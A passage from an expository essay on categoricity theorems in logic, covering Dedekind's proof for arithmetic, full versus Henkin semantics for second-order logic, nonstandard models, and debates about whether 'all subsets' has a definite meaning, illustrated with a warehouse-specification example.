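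Call a set of pairs hereditary if it contains (0, 0), with the first 0 from M and the second from K, and contains (S(a), S(b)) whenever it contains (a, b). Let F be the set of pairs that belong to every hereditary set. F is the smallest hereditary set. If F contains (a, b), call b a partner of a. The rest of the proof has four steps.

1. Everything in M has a partner. Let X be the set of elements of M that have one. 0 is in X, because F contains (0, 0). If a is in X and has the partner b, then F contains (S(a), S(b)), so S(a) is in X too. By induction in M, X is the whole of M.
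2. Nothing in M has two partners. Suppose 0 had a partner c other than the 0 of K. Deleting (0, c) from F would leave a smaller hereditary set, because 0 does not come next after anything and so no other pair in F requires (0, c) to be there. F is the smallest, so there is no such c. Now suppose that a has exactly one partner, b. Then S(b) is a partner of S(a). If S(a) had another partner c, only a pair (a′, b′) with S(a′) = S(a) and S(b′) = c could require (S(a), c) to be in F. By the second axiom a′ is a, so b′ is b and c is S(b) after all. Deleting (S(a), c) would therefore leave a smaller hereditary set again, which is impossible. By induction in M, everything in M has exactly one partner.
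3. Everything in K is the partner of something in M. The argument is that of step 1, with induction in K.
4. Nothing in K is the partner of two things in M. The argument is that of step 2 with M and K exchanged, again with induction in K.

So F matches M and K one to one, and it obeys the two instructions because it is hereditary. The match also preserves addition. It does so when y is 0, since f(x + 0) = f(x) = f(x) + 0, and if it does so for y then it does so for S(y):

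$$f(x + S(y)) = S(f(x + y)) = S(f(x) + f(y)) = f(x) + S(f(y)) = f(x) + f(S(y))$$

Multiplication works in the same way, and M and K are isomorphic.

Dedekind assembled the map from smaller maps on increasingly long initial stretches of the numbers. The version that uses a smallest set of pairs follows Stewart Shapiro's reconstruction, which Meadows (2013) discusses in *What Can a Categoricity Theorem Tell Us?* Joyce finishes the proof more quickly by using Dedekind's recursion theorem to get one map from M to K and another from K to M. Composing these maps in either order gives a function that satisfies the same recursive conditions as the identity function. Only one function can satisfy those conditions, so the two maps are inverses.

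The proof needs little set theory. Meadows carries out a version for countable models in a weak first-order theory of numbers and sets of numbers, and Maddy and Väänänen (2023), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, report that still weaker theories are enough. But the proof does need a strong reading of "every set". In step 1, X contains only elements of M, but its definition mentions K and F, which nobody can describe in the language of M. Under full semantics, the induction axiom still applies to X because it covers every subset of M. On a Henkin reading, X might not be among the sets the axiom covers, and the proof would then fail at step 1.

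### How induction excludes the late halt

Suppose a full model contains a nonstandard number u, one that can't be reached by counting from 0. Let R be the set {0, S(0), S(S(0)), …} of everything reachable. R contains 0 and the next number after each of its members, so by induction it contains everything in the model, including u. But u is not reachable, so no full model contains a nonstandard number.

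Dedekind explained in a letter to his critic Keferstein that a system containing the numbers may also contain "alien intruders", which a definition of the numbers must exclude. He thought it would be circular to define the genuine numbers as those reached by counting from the first in finitely many steps, because "finitely many" already presupposes arithmetic. He instead defined them as the things common to all sets that contain the first number and, for each member, the next number after it. The genuine numbers themselves form one such set, and it contains no intruders, so no intruder counts as a number. The definition refers to all sets instead of to counting.

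First-order Peano arithmetic can't do the same, because it has no variable X. In place of the induction axiom it has one axiom for every formula A(x) of the language:

$$\big(A(0) \wedge \forall x\,(A(x) \rightarrow A(S(x)))\big) \rightarrow \forall x\,A(x)$$

To rule out u, some formula would have to be true of exactly the members of R. No formula can be in a nonstandard model of these axioms, because its own induction axiom would then make it true of everything in the model, including u. There are also too few formulas to define every subset of an infinite domain, since a language has only countably many formulas and the domain has uncountably many subsets. Choosing better first-order axioms does not help. Meadows notes that even the set of all first-order truths of arithmetic has as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers.

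The domain of the warehouse specification contains people and crates as well as steps, so the writer has to add a predicate "Step" and restrict the axioms to the things it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this routine operation for second-order formulas in general. The late halt came from an endless list of sentences: a stop command at step 0, no halt at step 0, no halt at step 1, and so on. With the axioms in place, any finite part of this list still has a full model together with the specification, but the whole list does not. The halting clause requires a halt at some step, by induction that step is in R, and the list rules out a halt at every member of R.

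So in every full model of the specification, a halt that satisfies the clause comes finitely many steps after the command, though the clause still sets no deadline.

### Truth values for every sentence of arithmetic

Since all full models of the axioms are isomorphic, every sentence of arithmetic is either true in all of them or false in all of them. For example, "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" has the same truth value in every full model, whether or not anyone can prove it.

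Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if a consistent set of axioms includes enough arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation follows from the second-order axioms under full semantics, so no system of proof can capture everything that follows from them.

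For a machine whose program and inputs are given, "the program halts" can be translated into a sentence of arithmetic, so it too has the same truth value in every full model. But the axioms of the warehouse specification determine only the structure of the steps, not when commands arrive, so different patterns of "Stop" and "Halt" give non-isomorphic models. Shapiro calls a theory algebraic if it is meant to have many different models, as the theory of groups is, and non-algebraic if it is meant to describe one structure. The warehouse specification is algebraic about runs, since it is supposed to permit many different ones, but non-algebraic about time.

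Other parts of mathematics have theorems like Dedekind's. *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection* (2020) observes that essentially all the fundamental structures of mathematics have categorical descriptions, usually in second-order logic. For the real numbers, the crucial axiom is that every non-empty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound. A specification that mentions speeds and distances could include this axiom and so exclude countable models, which lack most of the reals.

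### The crates are still there

A categoricity theorem shows that any two models of a theory are isomorphic. It cannot rule out the relabelled models that the Push-Through Construction produces, because they are isomorphic to the original by design.

The even numbers satisfy all three of Dedekind's axioms if S(x) means x + 2. Likewise, "step" in the warehouse could mean every trillionth tick of the system's clock, with S taking each of these ticks to the next. At a thousand ticks a second, a deadline of ten steps would then fall more than three hundred years after the command. This model has exactly the structure the writer intended, so no categoricity theorem could rule it out. For the same reason, no such theorem could rule out the crate reading of "human".

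Mathematicians rarely mind this. Dedekind compared passing from one system of numbers to another with translating a theorem into another language. In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that set theorists have identified the numbers with different sets. In John von Neumann's scheme 2 is {∅, {∅}}, and in Ernst Zermelo's it is {{∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. Arithmetic is the same in both. Shapiro still wants number words to refer to definite things, and proposes that "27" refers to a place in an abstract structure that many systems of objects can share. Button and Walsh reply that the construction also yields systems in which "27" stands for anything one likes, so Shapiro still has to explain why "27" refers to that place.

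*Mathematical determinacy and internal categoricity* separates determinate reference from determinate truth value. For arithmetic, full semantics fixes truth values but fixes reference only up to isomorphism. That is probably all a number theorist needs, but it isn't enough for the writer of the harm clause, who needs "Human" to refer to Ann.

The theorem also leaves open whether the axioms have any model, since it only compares models if there are some. Dedekind tried to prove separately that infinite sets exist. He considered the collection of everything he could think about and matched each thing with the thought of it. Thoughts of different things are different, and his own ego is not a thought, so the matching sends the whole collection one-to-one into a proper part of itself, which is impossible for a finite collection. Few mathematicians have accepted this proof, and modern set theory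 assumes as an axiom that an infinite set exists.

### Zermelo's theorem and the continuum hypothesis

In 1930 Zermelo proved a similar but weaker result for set theory. The theory is ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, with second-order axioms wherever the first-order version has one axiom per formula. In the form that Button and Walsh give:

*If two full models of second-order ZFC are not isomorphic, then one of them has the same structure as an initial segment of the other.*

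An initial segment is a lower part of the universe of sets. The sets in a full model come in stages, as Gödel's constructible sets do, but each new stage contains all subsets of the stage before, not only those that a formula can define. Two full models that match at one stage therefore match at the next. Zermelo's proof extends this match stage by stage, so the models can differ only in how many stages they have.

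Zermelo did not regard the difference in height as a defect. Maddy and Väänänen explain that he postulated an endless series of ever taller models and used it to answer the paradoxes of set theory. The collection of all sets in one model is too large to be a set in that model, but it is an ordinary set in the next.

The theorem appears to settle the status of a famous problem. The continuum hypothesis, which Cantor proposed, is that no infinite set of real numbers has a size strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the reals. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that first-order ZFC, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. But the sets that the hypothesis concerns all appear within a few stages of the first infinite one, and every full model continues far beyond that. So full models cannot disagree about it:

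$$\mathrm{ZFC}^2 \models \mathrm{CH} \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{ZFC}^2 \models \neg\mathrm{CH}$$

Here CH is the continuum hypothesis, and ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in every full model of the theory on the left. The countable models that Putnam used against Gödel are irrelevant here, because no full model of second-order ZFC is countable.

The logician Georg Kreisel made this point in 1967, and philosophers usually read him as arguing that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value even though nobody has found it. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) describes the argument's influence on later debates about second-order logic, including the work of Shapiro and Daniel Isaacson.

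Maddy and Väänänen doubt that Kreisel meant to prove this. On their reading, he wanted to distinguish two kinds of independence. Fraenkel's axiom of replacement implies that a function's values on a set form a set. It is independent of Zermelo's earlier axioms even under full semantics, because those axioms have a full model in which replacement fails. The continuum hypothesis is independent only of the first-order axioms. Many people at the time compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate, but Kreisel objected that the postulate is like replacement, since it is independent of the second-order axioms of geometry. This contrast holds whatever one thinks about definite truth values. The argument usually attributed to him needs the further premise that "all subsets" has a definite meaning. Kreisel knew this, and in an endnote to a 1969 paper he raised as a "simple-minded puzzle" whether it is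 circular to use the notion of a subset in axioms for sets.

### Why anyone is entitled to "all subsets"

These theorems all depend on full semantics, and Putnam objected that nothing in the use of the axioms determines that semantics. Button and Walsh describe several attitudes to categoricity theorems, three of which are ways of defending full semantics.

The most direct reply is that there is no problem, because we understand "all subsets" from the start, much as we understand "all" and "not". Button and Walsh find this view in Kreisel and Isaacson. If it is right, Dedekind's theorem explains how people with finite minds can single out an infinite structure using finitely many axioms.

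A defender of this view has to establish the thesis, as Meadows states it, that every structure has a unique superstructure formed by adding all the sets of its elements. ZFC proves this for every structure whose domain is a set, but citing that proof does not help, because a sceptic will ask which model of ZFC the proof is about.

Anyone who also says that full second-order logic is logic takes on a further commitment. Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, points out that it has a sentence, built entirely from logical symbols, that is true in every full model if the continuum hypothesis is true, and another that is true in every full model if the hypothesis is false. One of the two must then be a logical truth, and rejecting a logical truth is an error in reasoning. The defender can recommend that we reject neither sentence. But a reasoner may reject any assumption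 that leads to the denial of a logical truth, and mathematicians do not reject assumptions for conflicting with either of these sentences. Turner considers this version of the objection much harder to resist.

Someone who cares only about the natural numbers can avoid most of this by making a weaker claim. To exclude late halts, the induction axiom needs to cover only one set, R. But it is hard to specify R without using "finitely many", which would repeat the circularity that Dedekind wanted to avoid.

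The second defence starts from mathematical practice. Mathematicians talk about the natural numbers as a single structure, treat nonstandard models as unintended, and apply induction to any set of numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is beyond doubt that they use induction in its second-order form. No first-order theory accounts for the idea of a single structure, so the best explanation is that mathematicians understand something stronger than a first-order theory. Button and Walsh attribute this argument to Shapiro, who cites Alonzo Church as a predecessor.

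Mathematicians might accept the same theorems because they learned the same axioms and rules of proof, which also hold on Henkin readings. Shapiro's argument therefore needs to start from the stronger claim that there really is one structure they all mean. Almost everyone believes this about the natural numbers, but the argument then takes uniqueness as a premise. Meadows distinguishes using a categoricity theorem to show that our practice concerns a unique structure from using it to show that some axioms capture a structure we already believe to be unique. Shapiro's argument can support only the second use.

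The appeal to full semantics must also be more plausible than giving up uniqueness. In the 1960s, the logician Andrzej Mostowski gave up uniqueness for set theory. He concluded from Cohen's results that set theory was like group theory, with many different structures and none that is *the* universe of sets. He worried that set theory could then lose its central place in mathematics, and Button and Walsh note that a defender of full semantics could treat this worry as a reason to think we do grasp "all subsets". The inference is stronger for arithmetic, where far fewer people would accept a conclusion like Mostowski's. Even there, it supports only the claim that we have some resource beyond first-order logic, since adding just "there are finitely many" to a first-order language would explain the uniqueness of the numbers equally well.

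Shapiro's later defence, from 2012, drops the assumption that we must grasp either second-order logic or structures such as the numbers first. "Mathematics and logic are a seamless whole," he writes, and our understanding of each develops with and clarifies our understanding of the other. Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, reaches a compatible conclusion on technical grounds, finding it very difficult to see any real difference between the two as foundations. Kreisel answered his own puzzle similarly. Using the notion of a subset to explain subsets would be circular if the aim were to reduce that notion to something simpler, but one can also use a concept to state facts about it, as people do when they use "and" to explain when a sentence containing "and" is true.

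This is a good answer to the charge of circularity but a weaker one against Putnam, because unintended readings also interpret "number" and "every set" together. For example, on a reading where the numbers include a late step u and "every set" leaves out R, someone reasoning from the axioms would find that the two notions fit together perfectly. Induction holds for every set in the range, and no set in the range shows that u is not a genuine number. The holist would have to show that learning logic and arithmetic together leads people to the full reading and not to one of these others.

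## The case that second-order logic borrows its strength from set theory

Dedekind's theorem excludes a late step only if "every set" includes R, the set of everything reachable from 0. Critics answer that the meaning of "all subsets of the numbers" needs to be fixed as much as the meaning of "number" does, and that the only exact account of it comes from set theory, which has deviant models too. It also looks odd to explain number in terms of set, since, as Maddy and Väänänen remark, people who study the foundations of mathematics usually take number to be the more elementary idea.

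### A Henkin model with a nonstandard number

A Henkin model, named after the logician Leon Henkin, consists of an ordinary structure together with a collection H of subsets of its domain. (H also contains relations and functions, which work in the same way.) "Every x" ranges over the domain and "every X" ranges over H. The collection can leave sets out, but it has to satisfy the comprehension axioms, one for each formula φ that does not mention X:

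$$\exists X\,\forall x\,(X(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$$

H contains the set of objects that φ is true of. φ may refer to other sets in H or generalise over all of them. A full model is a Henkin model in which H contains every subset of the domain.

In 1950 Henkin proved that a second-order theory has a Henkin model whenever the standard rules of proof yield no contradiction from it. Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, gives an example with a nonstandard number. Start with Dedekind's three axioms, then add a new name c and an endless list of sentences:

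$$c \neq 0,\quad c \neq S(0),\quad c \neq S(S(0)),\quad \ldots$$

Any finite part of this theory has a full model, which consists of the ordinary natural numbers with c naming a large enough one. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, the whole theory is consistent, and by Henkin's theorem it has a Henkin model. In that model, c names a number that cannot be reached from 0 in finitely many steps.

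The numbers of this model begin with the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. After all of these come c and its neighbours (c − 1, c + 1 and so on), and further on there are numbers such as c + c. The induction axiom is true in the model because it quantifies only over the sets in H. R, the set of standard numbers, is not in H. If it were, induction would put c in R, but c is not a standard number. No second-order formula is true of exactly the standard numbers in this model, because comprehension would then put R in H.

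H still contains many infinite sets. A formula defines the even numbers, so H contains the set of them, which includes either c or c + 1. H also contains the set of numbers below c, which includes every standard number. Induction does not apply to this set, because it contains c − 1 but not c. Any set in H that contains all the standard numbers also contains some nonstandard ones, since otherwise it would be R. The nonstandard numbers have no first member, but H does not contain the set of them, so "every non-empty set of numbers has a first member" is still true in the model.

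In this way, Henkin semantics allows the late halt again. It also restores the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any second-order theory with a countable vocabulary and an infinite Henkin model has Henkin models of every infinite size.

### Every universe of sets has its own numbers

A defender of full semantics will say that this model is irrelevant, because H leaves out a subset and "every set" means every subset. But the same encyclopedia article gives the standard definition of full semantics in the language of set theory. "There is an X such that…" is true in a structure if there is a *set* of objects from the domain that makes the rest true. So what counts as full depends on what sets there are. ZFC, a first-order theory with many models, leaves much of this open, including how many subsets an infinite set has.

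Väänänen describes how a model of ZFC produces Henkin models. Suppose K is a countable model of ZFC whose numbers are the standard ones and whose sets are genuine sets with all their members. K contains only countably many of the uncountably many sets of numbers. The numbers and these sets form a Henkin model. This model is full by the definition of "full" as interpreted in K, because K contains no other sets of numbers, but seen from outside K, it lacks most of them.

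ZFC is a first-order theory, so the compactness argument with the name c applies to it too. If ZFC is consistent, the argument gives a model in which the object satisfying the definition of "the set of natural numbers" has a nonstandard member. R is not a set in that model. Dedekind's theorem still holds there, because it is a theorem of ZFC. Within each model of ZFC, then, all the structures that count as full models of the axioms of arithmetic are isomorphic, but the theorem gives no way to choose between one model's numbers and another's.

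In *First- or Second-Order Logic?*, Máté shows that what Dedekind's axioms entail can depend on the universe of sets in which second-order logic is interpreted. The example is Con(ZFC), the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. Suppose ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), so Con(ZFC) is false in some model of ZFC. Some number in that model codes a "proof" of a contradiction, and the number must be nonstandard, since no such proof exists. If second-order logic is interpreted in this model, Dedekind's axioms entail that ZFC is inconsistent. In a universe with only standard numbers, they entail that it is consistent. Máté concludes that we could have a categorical arithmetic without fixing every arithmetical truth value, "because we can't fix the world of sets we live in".

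Meadows gives a similar example using a much weaker theory of numbers and classes of numbers. A structure passes this theory's test for being well-founded if every non-empty class of its numbers has a least member. In one model of the theory, a structure in which first-order Peano arithmetic counts as inconsistent passes the test. By Dedekind's theorem, every other structure that passes is isomorphic to it. So every structure in which Peano arithmetic correctly counts as consistent fails the test, and is therefore nonstandard according to this model.

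Meadows considers fixing the theory of classes by proving that it is categorical too. A theory that adds families of classes proves that all full, well-founded models of the theory of classes are isomorphic. A further theory does the same for families, and the sequence continues without end. But each of these theories is first-order and has nonstandard models, and each is more complicated than the one before, so Meadows says "the ice is getting thinner". He compares categoricity theorems with consistency proofs. Gödel showed that a theory like arithmetic can be proved consistent only from assumptions that go beyond it, so such proofs give relative consistency. Meadows argues that categoricity theorems likewise give relative categoricity.

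### The missing proof system

People cannot show that they mean all subsets by reasoning with the standard rules. A complete set of rules for full semantics would let them do so, but Gödel showed that no mechanical system of rules is complete in this sense.

Gödel made the observation in his doctoral thesis, in a passage about the real numbers that Väänänen quotes. Suppose someone proved that the second-order axioms for the reals leave some problem unsolvable. If the completeness theorem held for second-order logic, the axioms would have two non-isomorphic models, one for each answer. But all full models of the axioms are isomorphic, so the theorem would fail. Gödel left the passage out of the published version, and Väänänen guesses that he did so because it would have distracted from the main result.

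The incompleteness theorem completed the argument by showing that no machine can list exactly the consequences of second-order Peano arithmetic under full semantics. Those consequences settle every sentence of arithmetic, so the machine would be listing a complete and consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, and the theorem rules this out.

The theory with the name c shows the gap more directly. It has no full model, so under full semantics every sentence follows from it, including 0 = 1. But every finite part of it has a full model, so any finite proof of 0 = 1 from the theory would have to use a rule that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood.

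In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, Väänänen distinguishes knowing that a sentence has a truth value from knowing which one it has. Categoricity gives only the first. Reasoning directly about full models of the axioms doesn't give the second, because those models are all copies of the numbers, and so saying that a sentence is true in every one of them is just saying that it is true of the numbers. Joel David Hamkins and Hans Robin Solberg make the same complaint about second-order ZFC in *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection*. Under full semantics, the theory settles the continuum hypothesis and nearly every other mathematical question, but nobody can use it to find the answers. In practice, people reason from principles about sets that they trust, which means that they are working in a first-order set theory.

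A defender can accept all this. Máté notes that a Platonist defines consequence in terms of models, so whether there is a complete method for finding consequences is a separate question. This seems right, since no machine can list the truths of arithmetic either, and few people infer that arithmetic has no definite truths. Gödel's result shows that rules of proof cannot make "all subsets" precise, but the phrase could still be precise for some other reason.

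### How much set theory is in the logic

A second-order sentence is valid if it is true in every full model. Väänänen measures how much set theory this notion contains using the Lévy hierarchy, which classifies statements by how they generalise over the whole universe of sets. A $\Pi_2$ statement has the form

$$\forall x\,\exists y\,P(x,y)$$

where x and y range over all sets and P generalises only over the members of sets already mentioned. The set of valid second-order sentences is $\Pi_2$-complete. This means that "φ is valid" is itself a statement of this form, and that a mechanical procedure turns any other statement of this form into a second-order sentence that is valid exactly when the statement is true.

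The procedure works with the negation of the $\Pi_2$ statement, "for some x, for every y, not P". By adapting Zermelo's axioms, one can write a second-order sentence whose full models are, up to isomorphism, certain tall initial segments of the universe of sets in which this negation is true. Their heights are chosen so that the negation is true in one of them exactly when it is true in the whole universe. So the second-order sentence has a full model if and only if the $\Pi_2$ statement is false, and the negation of the second-order sentence is valid if and only if the $\Pi_2$ statement is true.

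Anyone who knew all the valid sentences of second-order logic would therefore know the truth value of every $\Pi_2$ statement about sets. That would include all the truths about numbers, sets of numbers, sets of sets of numbers and so on through every finite level, and more. By contrast, a machine can list all the valid sentences of first-order logic. But these results describe second-order logic as a whole. Väänänen also proves that truth in any single structure with a categorical second-order description is strictly simpler than second-order validity. Someone who uses the logic only to describe the numbers needs a small part of it.

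Henkin models depend much less on the background set theory. Whether a structure and its collection H form a Henkin model of some sentence depends only on the structure and H, so adding new sets to the universe makes no difference. But a full model stops being full as soon as the universe gains a new subset of its domain. Väänänen counts this as a reason to regard Henkin semantics as the more reasonable of the two. (It still relies on the notion of a finite proof, as first-order logic does.)

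His two papers differ somewhat in emphasis. In the 2012 paper, he argues that second-order logic and set theory are equally categorical if we count only the full models of each, and that both have very many nonstandard models if we count every model their proof methods allow. People who call second-order logic categorical and set theory non-categorical are comparing the full models of one with all the models of the other. In the 2026 paper, he describes second-order logic as a powerful fragment of set theory. Second-order logic covers the subsets of one domain, while set theory can endlessly repeat the step from a set to all its subsets.

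Both papers point out that second-order logic does not imply that infinite structures exist. Its comprehension axioms are true even in a domain with a single object. To prove that some structure satisfies Dedekind's axioms, a mathematician has to assume a large enough domain. Väänänen calls these "large domain assumptions" and observes that they come close to what the axioms of set theory assert.

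### Skolem's dogma and Zermelo's postulate

Skolem and Zermelo argued about this in the 1920s and 1930s, and *Zermelo and the Skolem Paradox* (van Dalen and Ebbinghaus 1998) traces the dispute through Zermelo's unpublished papers. Skolem held that any axiomatic set theory makes notions such as "uncountable" relative to a model. He told a colleague this in the winter of 1915–16 but published it only in the 1920s, after he was surprised to see how many mathematicians regarded the axioms as an ideal foundation. In 1929 he wrote that one could introduce something absolutely uncountable only "by a pure dogma". John von Neumann understood Skolem's point by 1925 and called it one more reason for reservations about set theory, but Abraham Fraenkel still doubted the argument in 1928.

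Zermelo thought Skolem's paradox was a hoax. In a 1931 letter to Gödel he blamed the "finitistic prejudice" that every mathematical notion must be expressible by a finite combination of signs. Skolem allowed only subsets that certain formulas define, whereas Zermelo said he postulated subsets "in whatever a way they are formed". He had also objected to Fraenkel's earlier attempt to say which properties define sets, because it relied on the notion of a finite number, which he thought set theory should explain. In 1932 he began to develop a logic with infinitely long sentences. He tried to refute the paradox in a 1937 manuscript, but van Dalen and Ebbinghaus judge that the attempt fails.

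What Skolem called a dogma is much the same as what Zermelo called a postulate. Zermelo did not claim to derive it from anything more basic. In lectures in Warsaw in 1929, he said that the assumption of infinite domains had made all of arithmetic possible, and that only its success could justify it. This is the right kind of justification, since it doesn't presuppose what it is meant to support. But it supports infinite domains and the axioms about them better than it supports the full reading, because every theorem proved from the axioms of second-order logic is also true in the Henkin models.

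### Second-order logic in many universes

Mostowski, who compared set theory to group theory after Cohen's results, took a pragmatic view of which set theory to use. Hamkins goes further and holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real. On this view, "all subsets" has a different range in each universe, and none of these ranges is the single correct one. Much of his evidence comes from forcing, Cohen's method for extending a universe by adding new sets. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), he compares the continuum hypothesis to a light switch, because set theorists can make it true or false by moving to a larger universe.

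Hamkins applies the same view to numbers. The proof that the dots in "1, 2, 3, …" describe a unique structure needs a fixed concept of a set of numbers, although people think the dots have an absolute meaning. He argues that our confidence in the numbers should therefore not exceed our much less clear understanding of which sets of numbers exist. His evidence is weaker here than for the continuum hypothesis, since forcing never changes the numbers or the truths of arithmetic. He has no comparable method for arithmetic yet, but expects someone to find one eventually.

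Hamkins and Solberg show that whether a theory is categorical can depend on the universe of sets. Let A be the shortest full model of second-order ZFC and B the next shortest, assuming that both exist. B contains A as a set, and every full model in B is isomorphic to A. The statement "All full models of second-order ZFC are isomorphic" is therefore true in B but false in the larger universe, where A and B are both full models and are not isomorphic.

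Hamkins and Solberg's main objection is a dilemma for any account of second-order quantification. If the account consists of axioms that people can state and use, it leaves some questions open, as ZFC does. If it settles everything by assuming that the notion of a set is already definite in the metatheory, the theory in which one talks about models, it only moves the question of definiteness there from the original theory. Hamkins and Solberg say that talking about pluralities or concepts instead of sets makes no difference. They also quote an analogy of Hamkins's. Whatever the future brings, a person will die at some particular time and place, but this does not prove that the time and place are already determined. Similarly, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in every universe of sets, but it doesn't follow that it has a definite truth value.

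### Whether the argument is circular

Kreisel and Isaacson would reply that some models of ZFC do not have the right subsets. If a model contains nonstandard numbers, that is a reason to call it unintended, and its existence does not make "number" ambiguous. Väänänen also warns against concluding too much from nonstandard models. A theorem proved for every Henkin model is still true in the full model, so the proof establishes more than was needed. These replies are a good defence for someone who already believes that our quantifiers cover all subsets, but they give no reason to adopt that belief.

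In 1985 Shapiro gave a reason to think that "all subsets" is definite. Suppose there are two candidates for the collection of all subsets of a domain d, and some collection c belongs to one candidate but not to the other. If every member of c is a member of d, the candidate without c has left out a subset. If not, the candidate with c contains something that isn't a subset. At most one candidate can therefore be right. Meadows accepts every step and notes that a formal version would be a theorem of ZFC. But the argument depends on "member" having a single meaning. Someone who doubts that "all subsets" is definite can extend the doubt to membership, and no further axioms will remove it. Meadows admits that many people find this position unappealing, though he does not.

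Dedekind's proof needs little set theory. According to Maddy and Väänänen, the philosopher Charles Parsons questions even that little because it still assumes a well-determined range of predicates of numbers.

Dedekind's proof does not assume that the numbers are unique, and each of its steps is valid in every model of ZFC, so the proof itself is not circular. The argument becomes circular when someone uses the theorem to persuade a person who doubts that "number" picks out a single structure, because it then depends on there being a single collection of all subsets of the numbers. As Meadows argues, this is a claim about a more complicated structure that already includes the numbers, so anyone who accepts it has nothing left to doubt. The theorem can still serve the other purpose that Meadows distinguished, showing that the axioms capture a structure people already believe in.

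So the charge that holds in general is that there is no independent justification. That is compatible with "all subsets" being definite, and Meadows says that his argument is not meant to cast doubt on a unique model of arithmetic. Hamkins does cast doubt on one, but he needs the further premise that nothing else justifies our confidence in the numbers if categoricity theorems don't. People were confident about the numbers long before Dedekind's categoricity theorem of 1888, so their confidence must have had another source, though nobody has shown that this source justifies it.

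## Smaller additions: finiteness, computability and physical time

To exclude late numbers, induction needs to cover only R, the set of everything reachable from 0. So several philosophers have looked for an addition to first-order arithmetic that is smaller than "all subsets" and easier to justify. Their candidates include a quantifier for "finitely many", a rule of inference with infinitely many premises, people's ability to add, and the structure of time.

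Any logic strong enough to exclude late numbers, such as full second-order logic, lacks a complete proof system. Speitel (2024), in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, reports that Button and Walsh conclude from this that rules of proof can't fully specify the logic. A realist therefore has to explain it by describing its models, which is at least as hard as explaining the numbers.

### Finite, infinite and exactly as many

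Suppose a first-order language gains a quantifier Q, where Qx A(x) means that finitely many things are A. One further axiom then makes first-order Peano arithmetic categorical:

$$\forall x\,Qy\,(y < x)$$

Under the axiom, every number has only finitely many numbers below it. A late number u has 0, 1, 2 and so on below it, so the axiom excludes u. The new quantifier generalises only about objects, not sets. But a set is finite if it has n members for some natural number n. If the numbers of the metatheory include u, then the set of numbers below u counts as finite, and the axiom no longer excludes u. Button and Walsh quote the philosopher Stephen Read, who concludes that this sort of addition shifts the problem from the axioms to the semantics of the logic.

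Another quantifier, due to Härtig, expresses that there are exactly as many A's as B's. The extra axiom is that if there are exactly as many numbers below x as below y, then x = y. This is false in a model that contains u, because adding one member to an infinite set doesn't change its size, so there are exactly as many numbers below u as below u + 1. Although the axiom doesn't mention finiteness, its truth still depends on which sets exist, because "exactly as many" means that a one-to-one matching exists. If u belongs to the natural numbers of some universe of sets, that universe contains no matching between the numbers below u and those below u + 1, so the axiom holds there despite u.

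One could also allow infinitely long sentences, and list the numbers:

$$\forall x\,(x = 0 \,\vee\, x = S(0) \,\vee\, x = S(S(0)) \,\vee\, \ldots)$$

This excludes u only for someone who already knows how the dots continue. As Button and Walsh say, that was the original problem.

The omega rule uses infinitely many premises instead of an infinitely long sentence. It lets us conclude that all numbers are A from the premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, one for each numeral. Warren and Waxman (2019) note in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth* that Peano arithmetic with this rule proves every first-order truth about the numbers. This settles the truth value of every first-order arithmetical sentence, but the set of those truths still has nonstandard models. To exclude them, the rule would also have to hold for a predicate true of exactly the members of R. Every numeral names something reachable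 from 0, so the rule would then imply that everything is reachable.

Nobody can check infinitely many premises, but Warren and Waxman consider a machine that could. It tests whether each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, taking one minute for the first, half a minute for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it finishes in two minutes. If it finds no counterexample, it has established each separate case, but Peano arithmetic already proves each case that is true. The step from the separate cases to "all even numbers" still needs the omega rule. So we could use the machine to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it wouldn't explain why the conjecture has a definite truth value.

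### Rules that fix "infinitely many"

Speitel, writing in the journal *Ergo*, disputes the pessimistic conclusion. He argues that a word can have a definite meaning even if nobody can list all the truths that involve it. For "infinitely many", he proposes two rules:

1. From "at least one thing is A", "at least two things are A", and so on without end, infer "infinitely many things are A".
2. From "infinitely many things are A", infer any sentence on that list.

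Only one reading of the quantifier makes both rules preserve truth in every model. If infinitely many things are A, the premises of the first rule are all true, so its conclusion must be true too. If only five things are A, then "at least six things are A" is false, so by the second rule "infinitely many things are A" must also be false. Speitel concludes that people who reason in accordance with these rules mean "infinitely many" by the quantifier. They need no special mental power or prior grasp of the sequence of numbers.

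The first rule has infinitely many premises, which is awkward for a philosopher who wants to explain meaning through what people can do. In arithmetic, Speitel replaces it with a finite rule that lets us infer that infinitely many things are A if some relation puts the A's in a line with a first member and no last one. The primes, for example, start with 2, and for each prime there is a larger one. He proves that this rule and the original second rule together also fix the quantifier, provided that its meaning in a model depends only on which objects the model contains.

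But this finite rule may bring back the late numbers. Take a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic, and read "infinitely many numbers are A" as "beyond every number there is a larger one that is A". On this reading, no number has infinitely many numbers below it, not even u, since nothing beyond u is below u. The second rule still holds. The finite rule also holds for every relation that a formula of arithmetic can define, because Peano arithmetic proves that no such relation can put the numbers below u in a line without a last member. The original first rule would exclude this reading, since for each ordinary n there are at least n numbers below u. Speitel's proof excludes it by letting the relation be any relation on the domain, including those that no formula defines, and "any relation" is uncomfortably close to "all subsets". (Other philosophers make a similar demand of induction, that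 it hold for any predicate someone might later add to the language.)

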